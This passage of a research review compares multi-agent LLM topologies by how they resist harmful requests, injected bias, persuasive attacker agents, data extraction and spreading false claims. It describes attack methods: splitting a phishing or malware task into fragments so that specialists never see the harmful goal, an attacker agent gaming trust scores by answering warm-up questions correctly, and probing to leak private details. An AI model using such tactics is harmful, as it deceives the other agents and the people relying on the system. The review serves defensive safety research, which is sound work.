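A plausible explanation is that the graphs differ in which agents see the whole request. In the star, an orchestrator receives the request and gives four specialists one small instruction at a time. A specialist can fill in the text of a phishing email without reading the request to write one. In the mesh, agents see the goal and can pass work to any other agent, so each has a chance to refuse. On BrowserART, the mesh refused 78% of requests at the planning stage, and the star refused 45%.

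In the RedCode-Gen chain, a designer passes work to a coder, then a reviewer, then a tester. Coders normally receive specifications from designers, and a specification for malware may look like any other by the time it reaches them. Only 8.1% of requests were refused at the planning stage. The BrowserART chain, which goes from clicking to filling in forms, then scrolling, then navigating, doesn't follow a familiar workflow like this.

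The mesh's low harmful rate on BrowserART doesn't seem to be due to its being bad at using websites. It completed 81.0% of the harmless tasks, compared with 97.6% for the star. Giving its agents a shared memory raised its completion rate to 97.6% but raised its harmful rate only from 7.0% to 8.0%.

Changing the roles had a larger effect than changing the graph. On BrowserART, stars with a planner and one executor completed 3% to 5% of harmful requests, while stars with two, three and four specialists completed 38%, 27% and 31%, a wider range than across the three graphs. On RedCode-Gen, the completion rate fell from 25.6% to 17.5% as the number of specialists rose from two to four.

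These runs also test growth on a small scale, from three agents to five, and the two benchmarks show different trends. The runs add agents by dividing the work more finely, which may have little in common with adding agents that all do the same job. The comparison between graphs also includes a small change in the number of agents, since the star has five and the chain and mesh have four.

A different model can change the order again. With Llama 70B on BrowserART, the chain was the safest of the three graphs at 26%, compared with 35% for the star and 36% for the mesh. With GPT-5.4, no graph exceeded 3% on BrowserART, so there was little difference to rank. Zhou and colleagues found much smaller effects from changing the model. In their matched runs, using a better model turned at most 4.5% of failures into successes, while switching to the flat graph did so for 19% to 27%. A stronger model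 may be better at recognising a harmful request, but that does not help when a message is never delivered.

### A biased answer in five graphs

*Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) has the set-up closest to NetSafe's. Five agents running the same model receive the same facts about a person and answer one yes-or-no question, such as whether the person earns more than $50,000, will reoffend, or will soon return to hospital. At a chosen point, the experimenters replace an agent's answer with a sexist one, which is always "yes" for men and "no" for women and gives a stereotype as the reason. The agent then behaves normally again, unlike NetSafe's attacker. The experimenters count how many later decisions differ from those in a run without the replacement.

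Agents' decisions changed most in the chain, which NetSafe ranked safest, and in the cycle. They changed least in the complete graph and in the mesh, where each agent reads three others. With Qwen3-8B, the model that followed the bias most clearly, replacing the first answer in the chain changed the second agent's decision in about 25% of cases. In the complete graph, decisions rarely changed when up to three of the five agents' answers were replaced, and the rate reached 12% only when four were.

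Much of this disagreement probably arises because the two studies define a chain differently. In *Corrupting Ties*, messages travel one way and each agent speaks once, so the second agent reads the sexist answer before forming a view, whereas in NetSafe all agents first answer alone. The scoring also differs. Chataigner and colleagues count only decisions that the replaced answer could have influenced, which excludes agents beyond its reach. In NetSafe, such agents can make a chain look safer.

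The cycle gives some evidence that an earlier independent answer protects an agent. Its first agent answers again at the end, with its original answer in memory and after reading the fifth agent's. When the experimenters replaced the fifth agent's answer with a sexist one, the final decision of a Qwen3-8B cycle changed in about 14% of cases. Decisions changed much more often in the matching chain test, which replaced the fourth agent's answer just before the last agent decided. Both deciding agents read the sexist answer directly, but only the one in the cycle had already answered the question.

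That protection has limits. When the sexist answer came from the fourth agent in the cycle and the fifth passed on its own version, the final decision changed in 28% of cases. Chataigner and colleagues suggest that the first agent can recognise open sexism but not a polite paraphrase of the same conclusion. If so, a longer route from the attacker could sometimes make a claim more persuasive, whereas NetSafe found that distance from the attacker improves safety.

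The star's place in this ranking depends on which agents' answers are replaced. Replacing the hub's first answer changed about 27% of the outer agents' decisions, which is as bad as the result for the chain. Replacing the answers of one to three outer agents changed almost nothing, and replacing all four changed the hub's final decision in about 13.5% of cases. The attacker's position mattered much less in the NetSafe graph that was probably a wheel, but in this star the outer agents read only the hub.

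The size of these effects varied with the question and the model. In the chain, Qwen3-8B changed up to 44% of its decisions on hospital returns but no more than 15% on income. Gemma-4-26B changed many decisions in the chain but tended to move away from the sexist answer. Qwen3.5-9B changed 16% to 39% of its decisions between runs even with no replaced answer, so its results can't contribute much to a ranking of graphs.

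### Votes and designated agents

The graphs in *Corrupting Ties* also use different rules for the final decision. The complete graph and the mesh take a majority vote, while the star, chain and cycle use one designated agent's answer. Differences in final decisions between these two groups could therefore come from the graph, the decision rule or both.

One of the study's fairness measures is the gap between men and women in how often the system correctly answers "yes". With Qwen3-8B, this gap grew by up to 0.70 in the chain and 0.61 in the cycle, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the complete graph it grew by at most 0.25, even with four replaced answers. Some of the difference comes from the vote, since in one test of the mesh with four replaced answers, 10% of the individual decisions changed but only 5% of the final ones.

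The vote does not fully explain the result, because individual agents in the complete graph and mesh also changed their answers less often before the votes were counted. To separate the effect of the vote from that of the graph, Chataigner and colleagues would have needed to test a chain whose five agents vote and a complete graph in which one agent decides, but they tested neither.

Simple arithmetic shows how far a vote could distort a comparison at larger sizes. Suppose each of five agents is wrong with probability p = 0.2, independently of the others. A designated agent is wrong 20% of the time. A majority is wrong only if at least three agents are, which has probability

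10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ ≈ 0.058.

If each of 51 agents were independently wrong 20% of the time, the majority would almost never be wrong, while the designated agent would still be wrong 20% of the time. Graphs that vote would therefore rank above graphs that don't, even if the links between agents had no effect. The real advantage would be smaller because agents that have read the same false claim tend to make the same mistake, and voting would not help if every agent believed the claim.

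The harmful-request tests have a different rule. The specialists need each other's tools for many tasks, so one agent that recognises the harm and refuses may be enough to stop the work. If so, adding agents would make a system safer only when they see the whole request rather than fragments of it. None of these rules applies to NetSafe's joint accuracy, because it involves no final decision.

### What the rankings have in common

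No ranking of graphs holds across all these studies. The most consistent result is that one-way chains do badly. They came last among the three structures tested by Huang and colleagues and tied for last in the study by Zhou and colleagues. In *Corrupting Ties*, they and the cycle had the largest changes. With GPT-4o, they were the riskiest graph on two of the three misuse benchmarks, with BrowserART as the exception. The chain that did well in NetSafe runs both ways, so it doesn't directly contradict this pattern.

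Access to an untouched copy explains more cases than any ranking of graphs by name. It fits the judge in MAD, the extra link in the flat team, and the cycle's final agent, which has its own earlier answer. The original request plays a similar role when the request is harmful, since an agent that can read it has a chance to refuse. Most of this reasoning came after the results were known. The comparison between the sequential and flat teams is the closest to a direct test, because their graphs differ by only one link.

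If the explanation is right, the name of a graph doesn't reliably predict what happens as it grows. A one-way chain of 600 agents still gives its last agent only one version of the evidence. Adding workers under a supervisor helps if several of them do the same job, but may not help if each does a separate part of the job. None of the four studies increased the number of agents while keeping the roles and the decision rule the same.

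## Adding a few honest agents: dilution of a single attacker

The simplest way to enlarge a test is to keep one attacker and add honest agents that all do the same job. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) does this with groups of four to eight agents and also gives formulas for groups of any size. Both the experiments and the formulas point to dilution, meaning that a single attacker usually loses influence as each agent hears from more honest neighbours. NetSafe, by contrast, claims that larger systems are more vulnerable.

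### How the model updates a belief

Abedini and colleagues use the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which dates from 1990 and describes how people in a group change their opinions. Take one false claim, and let an agent's belief in it run from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). After each round, agent i's new belief is

b_i(t + 1) = γ s_i + (1 − γ) α b_i(t) + (1 − γ)(1 − α) Σ_j w_ij b_j(t).

The first term pulls the agent back towards s_i, the belief it held before reading any messages. Its weight, γ, is the agent's stubbornness. The second term keeps part of the current belief, b_i(t), and α sets the size of that part. The third term is a weighted average of the neighbours' current beliefs. The weight w_ij is the share of agent i's attention that goes to neighbour j, and each agent's weights add up to 1.

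Suppose an honest agent with γ = 0.2 and α = 0.5 started with a belief of 0 and now has a belief of 0.3, and its neighbours' beliefs average 0.6. Its next belief is 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.36. An attacker has γ = 1, so its belief never changes.

The agents read each other's messages and report a probability for each possible answer, without seeing this equation. The experimenters then fit γ, α and w to those reports. Across six language models and two tasks, the fitted equation explained 85% to 98% of the variation in beliefs. When Abedini and colleagues fitted it to the first rounds and predicted the last three, it still explained 77% to 97%. Those last rounds may have been easy to predict, because beliefs usually settled in fewer than ten rounds. Fitting the equation to groups of four and predicting groups of eight would be a harder test, and a more useful one for larger networks.

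### One attacker among six agents

The main experiment used six agents, ten rounds, and 100 questions from each of two sets. One set was CommonsenseQA, the source of NetSafe's CSQA questions. In the other, agents had to pick the right software tool from five names. The attacker defended a randomly chosen wrong answer. Abedini and colleagues kept only the questions that every honest agent got right by the end of a run without an attacker. On those questions, the attack success rate is the share of honest agents' answers that started right and ended wrong.

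The table gives this rate as a percentage for each model, averaged over both question sets and four combinations of personality instructions for the honest agents.

| Model | Star, attacker at hub | Complete | Star, attacker at leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.3 | 66.3 | 42.9 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 82.3 | 66.8 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 68.0 | 20.4 | 17.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 64.9 | 9.0 | 4.8 |
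| GPT-OSS-120B | 57.9 | 9.1 | 7.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 33.3 | 23.6 | 13.0 |
| Average | 65 | 33 | 24 |

All six models give the same order, which the equation also predicts for any group of three or more. The hub attacker had the highest rate in 47 of the 48 combinations of model, question set and instructions, and trailed the attacker in the complete graph by one point in the other. The ranking of the complete graph above the leaf is less reliable, since the leaf attacker matched or beat the attacker in the complete graph in 11 of the 48 combinations.

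The star is therefore the safest of these arrangements when the attacker is a leaf and the most dangerous when it is the hub. If all six agents were equally likely to be the attacker, the star's average rate would be (65 + 5 × 24)/6, or about 31%, almost the same as the complete graph's 33%. A designer who can protect the hub should prefer the star. A designer who can't must choose between the complete graph's moderate risk and the star's small chance of a severe one.

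The results with personality instructions contradict the equation's implication that agents who give more weight to others are always easier for an attacker to sway. With GPT-5 mini in the complete graph, the attack succeeded 2.5% of the time against highly agreeable agents and 15.5% of the time against moderately agreeable ones. In the star with the attacker at the hub, it succeeded 83% of the time against highly agreeable agents and 47% of the time against moderately agreeable ones. GPT-OSS-120B showed the same reversal. (The published table labels this trait "stubbornness", but it gives the attacker, which is supposed to be stubborn, a low value.)

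The likely reason is that agreeable agents in a complete graph follow the honest majority, while the leaves of a star have only the attacker to follow. The instructions for high agreeableness told agents to shift further when several others agreed. An equation that averages beliefs cannot reproduce this because it gives no extra weight to a majority.

### From four agents to eight

Abedini and colleagues then varied the group size from four to eight agents, with one attacker throughout, using five of the model families. The attacker was highly persuasive, and the honest agents were moderately persuasive and moderately stubborn.

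Attack success generally fell as the group grew. It fell most in the complete graph and in the star with the attacker at a leaf, and less in the star with the attacker at the hub, which remained the most dangerous arrangement. Abedini and colleagues plot the rates averaged over the three graphs and describe the differences between graphs only in words, so the size of each graph's improvement is unclear. The gap between the complete graph and the star with a leaf attacker could have widened, narrowed or closed.

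Any improvement under a hub attack is hard to explain, because each leaf reads only the hub and can't directly see how many other leaves there are. In the equation, adding leaves doesn't affect the existing ones. The measured fall could be noise, or the attacker may argue less effectively against each leaf when it has to answer seven dissenting leaves instead of three.

### A worked example with 6, 60 and 600 agents

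The experiment stops at eight agents, but the equation can be used for larger networks. This example gives equal weight to every neighbour, no weight to the current belief (α = 0), and a weight of 0.2 to an initial belief that is correct (0). The attacker's belief stays at 1. An honest agent's belief in the false claim is then 0.8 times the average of its neighbours' beliefs, and its error equals that belief. The results all illustrate the model and are not measurements of language models.

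In a complete graph of n agents, each honest agent reads one attacker and n − 2 honest agents. By symmetry, the honest agents all settle at the same error x, so

x = 0.8 × [1 + (n − 2)x]/(n − 1).

Multiplying by n − 1 and collecting the terms in x gives

x = 0.8/(1 + 0.2(n − 2)).

With six agents, x is 0.8/1.8, or 0.44. With 60 it is 0.8/12.6, or 0.063.

The same method works for the other graphs. In the star with the attacker at the hub, every leaf reads only the attacker and settles at 0.8, whatever the group's size. In a long chain with the attacker at one end, each agent's error is half that of the neighbour nearer the attacker, so the errors are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. The table gives the mean error of the honest agents.

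| Graph and attacker's position | 6 agents | 60 agents | 600 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, end | 0.21 | 0.017 | 0.0017 |
| Star, leaf | 0.28 | 0.029 | 0.0030 |
| Complete | 0.44 | 0.063 | 0.0066 |
| Star, hub | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The order is the same at every size, so Kendall's tau is 1. But the gap between the chain and the complete graph shrinks from 0.24 to 0.05 and then to 0.005. With 600 agents, a designer who avoids a star with an exposed hub would have little reason to prefer any of the other three options, at least if the average is what matters.

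The errors of all 599 honest agents add up to about 1.0 for the chain, 1.8 for the star with a leaf attacker, 4.0 for the complete graph and 479 for the star with a hub attacker. In the first three, a single attacker does a limited amount of harm, and the mean error falls because that harm is spread over more agents. The complete graph's total is about twice the chain's at six agents and four times at 600. If each misled agent can do damage by itself, such as by sending money, these totals matter more than the means, and the choice of graph still matters in a large group.

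The chain ranks first because the attacker is at its end. Moving the attacker to third place in a six-agent chain raises the mean error from 0.21 to 0.43, nearly as high as in the complete graph. In a chain of 60, putting the attacker in the middle doubles the mean error to 0.034, which is higher than in the star with a leaf attacker. NetSafe also put its attacker at the end of the chain in its main runs.

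### NetSafe's five graphs in the same model

Applying the same settings to NetSafe's five graphs, with its attacker positions, gives these mean errors.

| Graph | 6 agents | 60 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Chain, attacker at end | 0.21 | 0.017 |
| Cycle | 0.38 | 0.034 |
| Complete | 0.44 | 0.063 |
| Binary tree, attacker at root | 0.45 | 0.036 |
| Wheel, attacker at hub | 0.57 | 0.57 |

At six agents, this order matches the one NetSafe measured on CSQA and differs from the order on Fact by one swapped pair. A random order would match the CSQA ranking once in 120 tries, so the equation probably captures some of what happened in those runs. But the complete graph and the tree are too close to separate, and a lower weight on neighbours can reverse their order.

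At 60 agents, the tree clearly overtakes the complete graph, so tau between the two sizes is 0.8. The chain is still the safest graph and the wheel the least safe. The wheel's error does not fall, because each outer agent still reads the attacker and two others. If the model is right, NetSafe's best and worst graphs would keep their places with one attacker, but the order of the graphs between them would change, and the wheel would fall much further behind.

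### Stubbornness and attention

Dilution depends on honest agents holding on to their initial beliefs. If their stubbornness is γ instead of 0.2, the error in the complete graph is (1 − γ)/(1 + γ(n − 2)). At γ = 0.02, 60 agents have an error of 0.45, about the same as six agents at γ = 0.2. At γ = 0, the error is 1 for every n. Abedini and colleagues prove more generally that one agent that never changes its belief eventually converts every agreeable agent it can reach, directly or through others.

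When γ = 0 and α = 0, adding agents only delays the takeover. In a complete graph, the honest agents' error after ten rounds is 0.89 in a group of six, 0.16 in a group of 60 and 0.02 in a group of 600, but it approaches 1 over time in all three. In an experiment that always stops after ten rounds, this delay could look like dilution.

Dilution also depends on the attacker's share of attention shrinking as the group grows. If the attacker keeps the 20% share it has in a group of six agents with equal weights, perhaps by writing more forcefully than the others, the error in the complete graph stays at 0.44 at any size. In the star, if the attacker is a leaf that holds 20% of the hub's attention, the error levels off at 0.26.

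The attention an attacker needs to keep control grows more slowly than the group, but in a large group it is much more than an equal share. Abedini and colleagues say that an attacker dominates if its belief accounts for more than half of the network's average. With the weights in the worked example, this takes 17% of each agent's attention in a complete graph of six, which is less than the equal share. In a group of 60, it takes 24%, which is 14 times the equal share.

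Language models do not always give equal weight to the messages they read. In one published run with Gemini 3 Flash, the hub of a star read messages from four honest leaves and one attacker, which claimed that the obvious answer was a trap. After one reading, the hub put a probability of 0.8 on the attacker's answer. If every honest agent had started with a probability of 0.1 on that answer, as one of them did, equal weights would have taken the hub to 0.28 at most. The other honest agents shifted to the attacker's answer a round later. This is a single example chosen to illustrate the attack, but it shows that one persuasive argument can outweigh four plain ones.

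In one test of trust scores as a defence, the system's owner scored each agent on ten warm-up questions, attached the scores to the agents' messages, and told every agent to follow the most trusted agents instead of the majority. The attacker got round this by answering the warm-up questions correctly. With GPT-OSS-120B, its success rate rose from 9% without scores to 95% with them. Adding honest agents is unlikely to help much if trust scores lead the other agents to follow the attacker.

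### Keeping the share of attackers fixed

The worked example has one attacker in every group. Suppose instead that attackers make up a fifth of each honest agent's neighbours in a complete graph, which means one attacker among 6 agents, 12 among 61 and 120 among 601. The error then satisfies

x = 0.8 × (0.2 + 0.8x),

so x is 0.16/0.36, or 0.44. The number of agents has dropped out, and extra honest agents bring no benefit if attackers arrive at the same rate.

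Keeping the share of attackers fixed can also change the safety ranking of the graphs. With ten attackers among 60 agents, the mean error is 0.40 for the complete graph, 0.23 for a star with an honest hub, and 0.36 for a chain with an attacker in every sixth place, so the chain is no longer the safest. If the ten attackers are all at one end of the chain, its error is only 0.02. A ranking of large chains under several attackers is therefore of little use unless the experimenter states where the attackers are.

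Under the equation, errors also rise smoothly with the share of attackers. Agents that follow majorities, as the agreeable ones seem to, may instead resist a small group of attackers and then switch to its position together once the group reaches a critical size.

### More agents against random failures

The number of agents has a different effect when faults are random. In *ResMAS*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) had each agent fail with probability p in every round and give a random answer when it failed. The agents discussed a question for three rounds and then took a majority vote. The researchers measured accuracy at six values of p from 0 to 1. Resilience is the average accuracy over that range divided by the accuracy with no failures, so a score of 1 would mean that failures did no harm.

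The researchers tested 30 random graphs on chess questions, and resilience generally rose with the number of agents and the number of links. They then trained a language model to design resilient graphs for 10, 15 and 20 agents and adjusted the agents' instructions to suit. Links in these graphs run one way, and the table gives the resilience with one and three links per agent.

| Task | 10 agents, 10 / 30 links | 15 agents, 15 / 45 links | 20 agents, 20 / 60 links |
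|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition maths) | 0.813 / 0.806 | 0.847 / 0.837 | 0.849 / 0.853 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 0.766 / 0.780 | 0.808 / 0.815 | 0.817 / 0.839 |
| Chess moves | 0.798 / 0.814 | 0.810 / 0.787 | 0.790 / 0.823 |

Going from 10 agents to 20 improves the maths and multiple-choice results by 0.04 to 0.06 but makes little difference in chess. Tripling the number of links has a weaker effect. It raises resilience in six of the nine comparisons and lowers it in three, never by more than 0.033. Some of these differences may come from the design process, because the graphs and instructions differ from cell to cell. Random graphs with one shared instruction give a cleaner comparison. With instructions tuned by an existing method called OPRO, going from 10 agents to 20 raised average resilience from 0.75 to 0.83 in maths, from 0.76 to 0.80 in multiple choice and from 0.68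 to 0.77 in chess.

At p = 0.2, a fifth of the agents fail in each round on average, whether there are 10 or 20 of them, so this gain doesn't come from diluting a single fault. In the worked example, a complete graph with a fifth of its agents malicious gained nothing from growth, because attackers all push the same wrong answer. Random failures rarely agree with each other, so a larger vote outweighs them. Much of the gain may come from voting rather than from the links. Testing a group of unlinked agents that only vote would show how much.

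### More links and leaked secrets

In *Topology Matters*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) measured how much private data an attacker could extract from another agent. The target agent received a document of made-up personal details, such as names, dates and identity numbers. The attacker asked it questions, pretending only to be thorough, and the other agents cooperated normally. The score is the percentage of 104 private details that an observer could recover from the attacker's final message after up to ten rounds.

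They tested six graphs, each with four, five and six agents, and averaged the leakage over different positions of the attacker and the target. Each cell in this table gives the average leakage at the three sizes.

| Graph | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 29.7 / 29.0 / 25.3 | 16.5 / 17.0 / 18.7 |
| Wheel | 25.8 / 20.7 / 23.6 | 14.3 / 16.1 / 15.0 |
| Star | 24.3 / 22.5 / 23.2 | 14.4 / 14.9 / 16.4 |
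| Cycle | 24.4 / 18.1 / 17.0 | 15.4 / 11.9 / 12.8 |
| Binary tree | 17.5 / 6.8 / 15.1 | 15.2 / 11.7 / 12.4 |
| Chain | 19.2 / 16.0 / 13.0 | 11.9 / 13.3 / 11.5 |

The complete graph leaks most at every size with both Llama and DeepSeek. The full ranking is less stable. Tau between the four-agent and six-agent rankings is 0.73 for Llama and 0.47 for DeepSeek. It is 0.47 for GPT-4o and only 0.07 for GPT-4o-mini, but these two models leaked less than 8% in every graph, so noise could easily reorder the graphs.

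The tree's sudden dip at five agents is probably an accident of sampling. To save money, Liu and colleagues tested only a third of the possible positions in each tree, and the pairs they drew included neighbours at four and six agents but not at five.

Distance explains most of the effect of network growth on leakage. In the six-agent chain with Llama, a target at one end leaked 21.8% to an attacker next to it, and 13.5%, 6.4%, 3.5% and 1.3% to attackers two, three, four and five links away. Adding agents to a chain creates more distant pairs, so average leakage falls. In a complete graph, every attacker is still next to its target, and between four and six agents leakage fell by about 4 points with Llama and rose by about 2 with DeepSeek. If this pattern continues, the difference between the chain and the complete graph should grow with size. In the worked example of a false claim, the difference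 shrank because every honest neighbour in a complete graph weakened the attacker's influence, but honest neighbours cannot undo a leak once the attacker has read the secret.

Both studies find that adding agents tends to help a little or do no harm. They differ about links, because an extra link brings another answer to compare, which can correct a mistake, but also gives private data another way to leak. The studies also test different graphs. Even in the densest *ResMAS* designs, each agent reads only three others on average, slightly fewer than in a six-agent wheel, so *ResMAS* provides no evidence that a complete graph of 20 agents would be the most resilient. A system that has to be accurate and protect private data would do better to add agents while keeping the number of neighbours fixed. In *ResMAS*, going from 10 to 20 agents with three links each raised resilience on all three tasks.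 In the leakage tests, the chain, which also grows without adding neighbours, leaked less with six agents than with four for all four models.

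## Spread models fitted to a few agents and applied to larger graphs

Spread models, which researchers borrow from the study of disease, are cruder than the opinion-averaging model because an agent either carries a message or doesn't, and can't be partly convinced. In each round, a carrier has some chance of passing the message to each agent that reads its output, and some chance of dropping the message. An experimenter can estimate both chances from a few agents and then compute the outcome on a graph of any size. This takes very little computing, but it only works if the two chances stay the same when the graph changes.

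### Rates fitted to five agents

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, fitted a spread model to groups of five agents. They gave one agent a random, meaningless codeword, then recorded over five rounds which agents' outputs contained it exactly as written. They ran 20 trials on each of four graphs. The codeword is easy to track because nobody has to judge whether an agent has accepted it. However, this method measures copying, and an agent may repeat a meaningless string more readily than it adopts a false claim.

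Let β be the chance that one carrier passes the message to one reader in a round, and δ the chance that a carrier drops it. An agent that reads m carriers then picks up the message with probability

1 − (1 − β)^m.

With β = 0.37, one carrier succeeds 37% of the time and four together succeed 84%. The table gives the fitted rates. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared difference between the fitted and observed shares of carriers, in percentage points.

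| Graph | Passing rate β | Dropping rate δ | Typical error | Final share of carriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0.000 | 2.8 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 2.8 | 92% |
| One-way chain with some return links | 0.85 | 0.020 | 6.7 | 82% |
| Complete | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4.0 | 98% |

The errors are small, but a close fit was easy to get because each fit adjusts two numbers to match only four points, with the first round used to set the starting level. Xie and colleagues also started every agent in the model at the same probability of carrying the codeword, equal to the observed average after round one. The last agent in the modeled chain may therefore carry the codeword from the outset, although in a real chain it must cross four links to get there. A good fit thus gives little evidence of how distance affects spread, and distance is the main difference between a chain of five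 and a chain of 600.

The fitted rates don't transfer between graphs. If one agent in a complete graph of five carries the codeword, the predicted share of carriers after one round is 50% with the rate fitted to that graph and 94% with the rate fitted to the chain.

The fitted passing rates also don't transfer between systems with the same graph. Xie and colleagues refitted the model to runs of six existing agent frameworks in which an attacker had planted a false claim. The two frameworks with chain graphs had passing rates of 0.99 and 0.59, the two with stars 0.47 and 0.22, and the two with complete graphs 0.36 and 0.27. The model's typical error rose to about 17 points.

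A model with a single passing rate also misses differences between agents. In the two star frameworks, a false notice reached every agent when it was planted at the hub, but only 10% of agents in one framework and 16% in the other when it was planted at a leaf. If carriers never drop a message and every link has the same positive passing rate, the message must eventually reach everyone from any starting point. The hubs evidently passed on much less than the average rate implies.

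The complete graph's low rate may reflect divided attention, because each agent reads four messages per round instead of one. If β stays at 0.37 in a complete graph of 600 agents, a single carrier passes the codeword to about 220 agents in the first round, and practically everyone has it after the second. If β instead shrinks in proportion to the number of messages each agent reads, the codeword needs about seven rounds to reach half the group. Five-agent runs are not enough to determine which assumption is right.

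### The spread threshold

The fitted model also gives a quick test of whether a message will take hold at all. Early on, few agents carry the message, so an agent rarely receives it from two neighbours at once. If s_i is the probability that agent i carries it, then approximately

s_i(t + 1) = (1 − δ) s_i(t) + β Σ_j a_ij s_j(t),

where a_ij is 1 if agent i reads agent j and 0 otherwise. The grid of all these ones and zeros is the link matrix. Adding up over neighbours, round after round, eventually multiplies the total by a fixed number λ, the largest eigenvalue of the link matrix. The number of carriers therefore changes by a factor of 1 − δ + βλ per round, and it grows if

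β/δ > 1/λ.

The right-hand side is the spread threshold. A graph with a high threshold is safer because a message can spread only if it passes easily between agents relative to how often they drop it.

The eigenvalue λ measures how fast the possible routes for a message multiply. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) derives this interpretation from the same condition. In a cycle, a message can go two ways from every agent, so the number of routes doubles with each link and λ is 2. In a complete graph of n agents, λ is n − 1. In a star, a message can go n − 1 ways from the hub but only one way from a leaf. The number of routes therefore grows by a factor of n − 1 every two links, which makes λ, the average factor per link, the square root of n − 1. For a two-way chain, *Bipartition of graphs based on the normalized cut and spectral methods* (2012) gives a formula whose largest value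 is 2cos(π/(n + 1)). This is slightly under 2 because the end agents have only one neighbour.

| Graph | λ, 6 agents | λ, 600 agents | Threshold, 6 agents | Threshold, 600 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1.80 | 2.00 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Binary tree | 1.90 | 2.7 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Cycle | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Star | 2.24 | 24.5 | 0.45 | 0.041 |
| Wheel | 3.45 | 25.5 | 0.29 | 0.039 |
| Complete | 5 | 599 | 0.20 | 0.0017 |

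Between six and 600 agents, only the tree and the cycle swap places in the ranking. They tie at seven agents, and the tree has the lower threshold from eight onward. The gaps between thresholds change far more than the order does. The chain's threshold is less than three times the complete graph's at six agents and about 300 times as high at 600.

A larger reversal appears when the comparison includes a graph in which every agent has eight neighbours. Its λ is 8 at any size. The star's λ reaches 8 at n = 65, so the star has the higher threshold below 65 agents and the lower one above. If β is a tenth of δ, the message dies out in both graphs with 60 agents. With 600, it still dies out in the eight-neighbour graph but keeps spreading in the star. A comparison with ten agents would have favoured the star by a wide margin.

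This simplicity made the threshold popular in the study of epidemics. In *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?*, Prakash, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2010) showed that for all the standard disease models, the threshold on a two-way graph depends only on λ and one constant set by the disease.

### When the threshold misleads

The calculation treats neighbours as independent. *Epidemic Spread in Human Networks* (2011) identifies this as the only approximation in a widely used version of the model. The approximation can be poor in sparse graphs. In a cycle, for example, an agent usually received the message from one of its two neighbours, so it can pass the message only to the other.

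Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié, in *Thresholds for virus spread on networks*, give the cycle as a counterexample to the threshold test. In their model, a carrier tries to pass the message to each neighbour once and then stops for good, so δ is 1. With β = 0.6, βλ is 1.2 and the test predicts growth. But the message can only travel outwards in two directions, and on average it reaches 1.5 agents on each side. The expected total, including the first agent, is therefore four, whether the cycle has 60 agents or 600. Draief and colleagues do prove that the test is right for every graph when βλ is below 1, in which case a message from one agent reaches a share of the group that shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

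Even that can hide large differences between starting points in a star. In a star of 600 agents with β = 0.04, just below the threshold, a message that starts at the hub reaches 25 agents on average, and one that starts at a leaf reaches two. The average outbreak size also rises smoothly with β, even at the threshold.

A star does have a sharp threshold, at least in the approximate equations, if agents can pick up a message again after dropping it. *Virus Dynamics on Starlike Graphs* (2011) proves that the message then dies out below the threshold, while above it the share of agents holding the message settles at a constant level. Which version suits language models depends on whether an agent that has rejected a claim keeps rejecting it or accepts it when a neighbour repeats it.

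In the one-way chain tested by Xie and colleagues, no route returns to an earlier agent, so every route ends and λ is 0. By the threshold test, the codeword should have faded, but it reached 92% of the agents because it travelled the whole chain before many of them had dropped it.

The test also needs the ratio of β to δ, and δ was often so close to zero that small errors in it could change the ratio greatly. Two sets of undefended runs on AutoGen, a complete-graph framework, gave ratios of about 180 and 2.6. Xie and colleagues recognise this problem and instead use the difference βλ − δ, where a positive value means growth. But when they added a filter that checks claims before agents pass them on, the difference stayed positive in all four filtered settings, even though the final share of carriers was only 4% to 18%. If agents rarely drop a message, every connected two-way graph is above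 its threshold, so it is more useful to compare how fast the message travels.

### Copying one neighbour or following a fraction

Every spread model so far assumes that one carrier can be enough to infect an agent and that honest neighbours offer no protection. In these models, an agent that reads one false message and 58 correct ones is as likely to adopt the false one as an agent that reads only the false message. That may be right for a codeword, but agents might need to see a certain share of their neighbours in error before they adopt a false claim about a disputed fact.

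Suppose an honest agent errs when more than 15% of its neighbours do. In a complete graph of six agents, a single attacker makes up 20% of each honest agent's five neighbours, so all the honest agents err in the first round. In a complete graph of 60, the attacker makes up only 1.7% of each honest agent's 59 neighbours, so no honest agent errs. The table gives the number of rounds until every honest agent errs.

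| Graph and attacker's position | 6 agents | 60 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1 | Never |
| Star, leaf | 2 | Never |
| Star, hub | 1 | 1 |
| Binary tree, root | 2 | 5 |
| Cycle | 3 | 30 |
| Chain, end | 5 | 59 |

The chain eventually fails at either size because the next agent in line always has at least half its neighbours in error. With six agents, the chain looks like the best of these graphs because it takes the longest to fail. With 60, the complete graph is safe against one attacker, while the chain still fails. The complete graph becomes safe when the number of agents rises from seven, where the attacker is one of each other agent's six neighbours (16.7%), to eight, where it is one of seven (14.3%). Experiments with six and eight agents would therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the complete graph.

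Under copying, the complete graph is the worst of these graphs at every size, because it has the lowest threshold and the fastest spread. A complete graph of 60 agents can therefore be the safest arrangement or the most dangerous, depending on how each agent responds to disagreement. Even under the fraction rule, a large complete graph can fail suddenly. Nine attackers among 60 agents make up just over 15% of each honest agent's neighbours, which is enough to capture the whole group at once, while a group of 600 takes 90 attackers.

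A third possibility is that agents respond to a fixed number of neighbours, such as any two. One attacker then captures no other agents in any of these graphs, but two capture a complete graph of any size in one round, so adding honest agents does not protect it.

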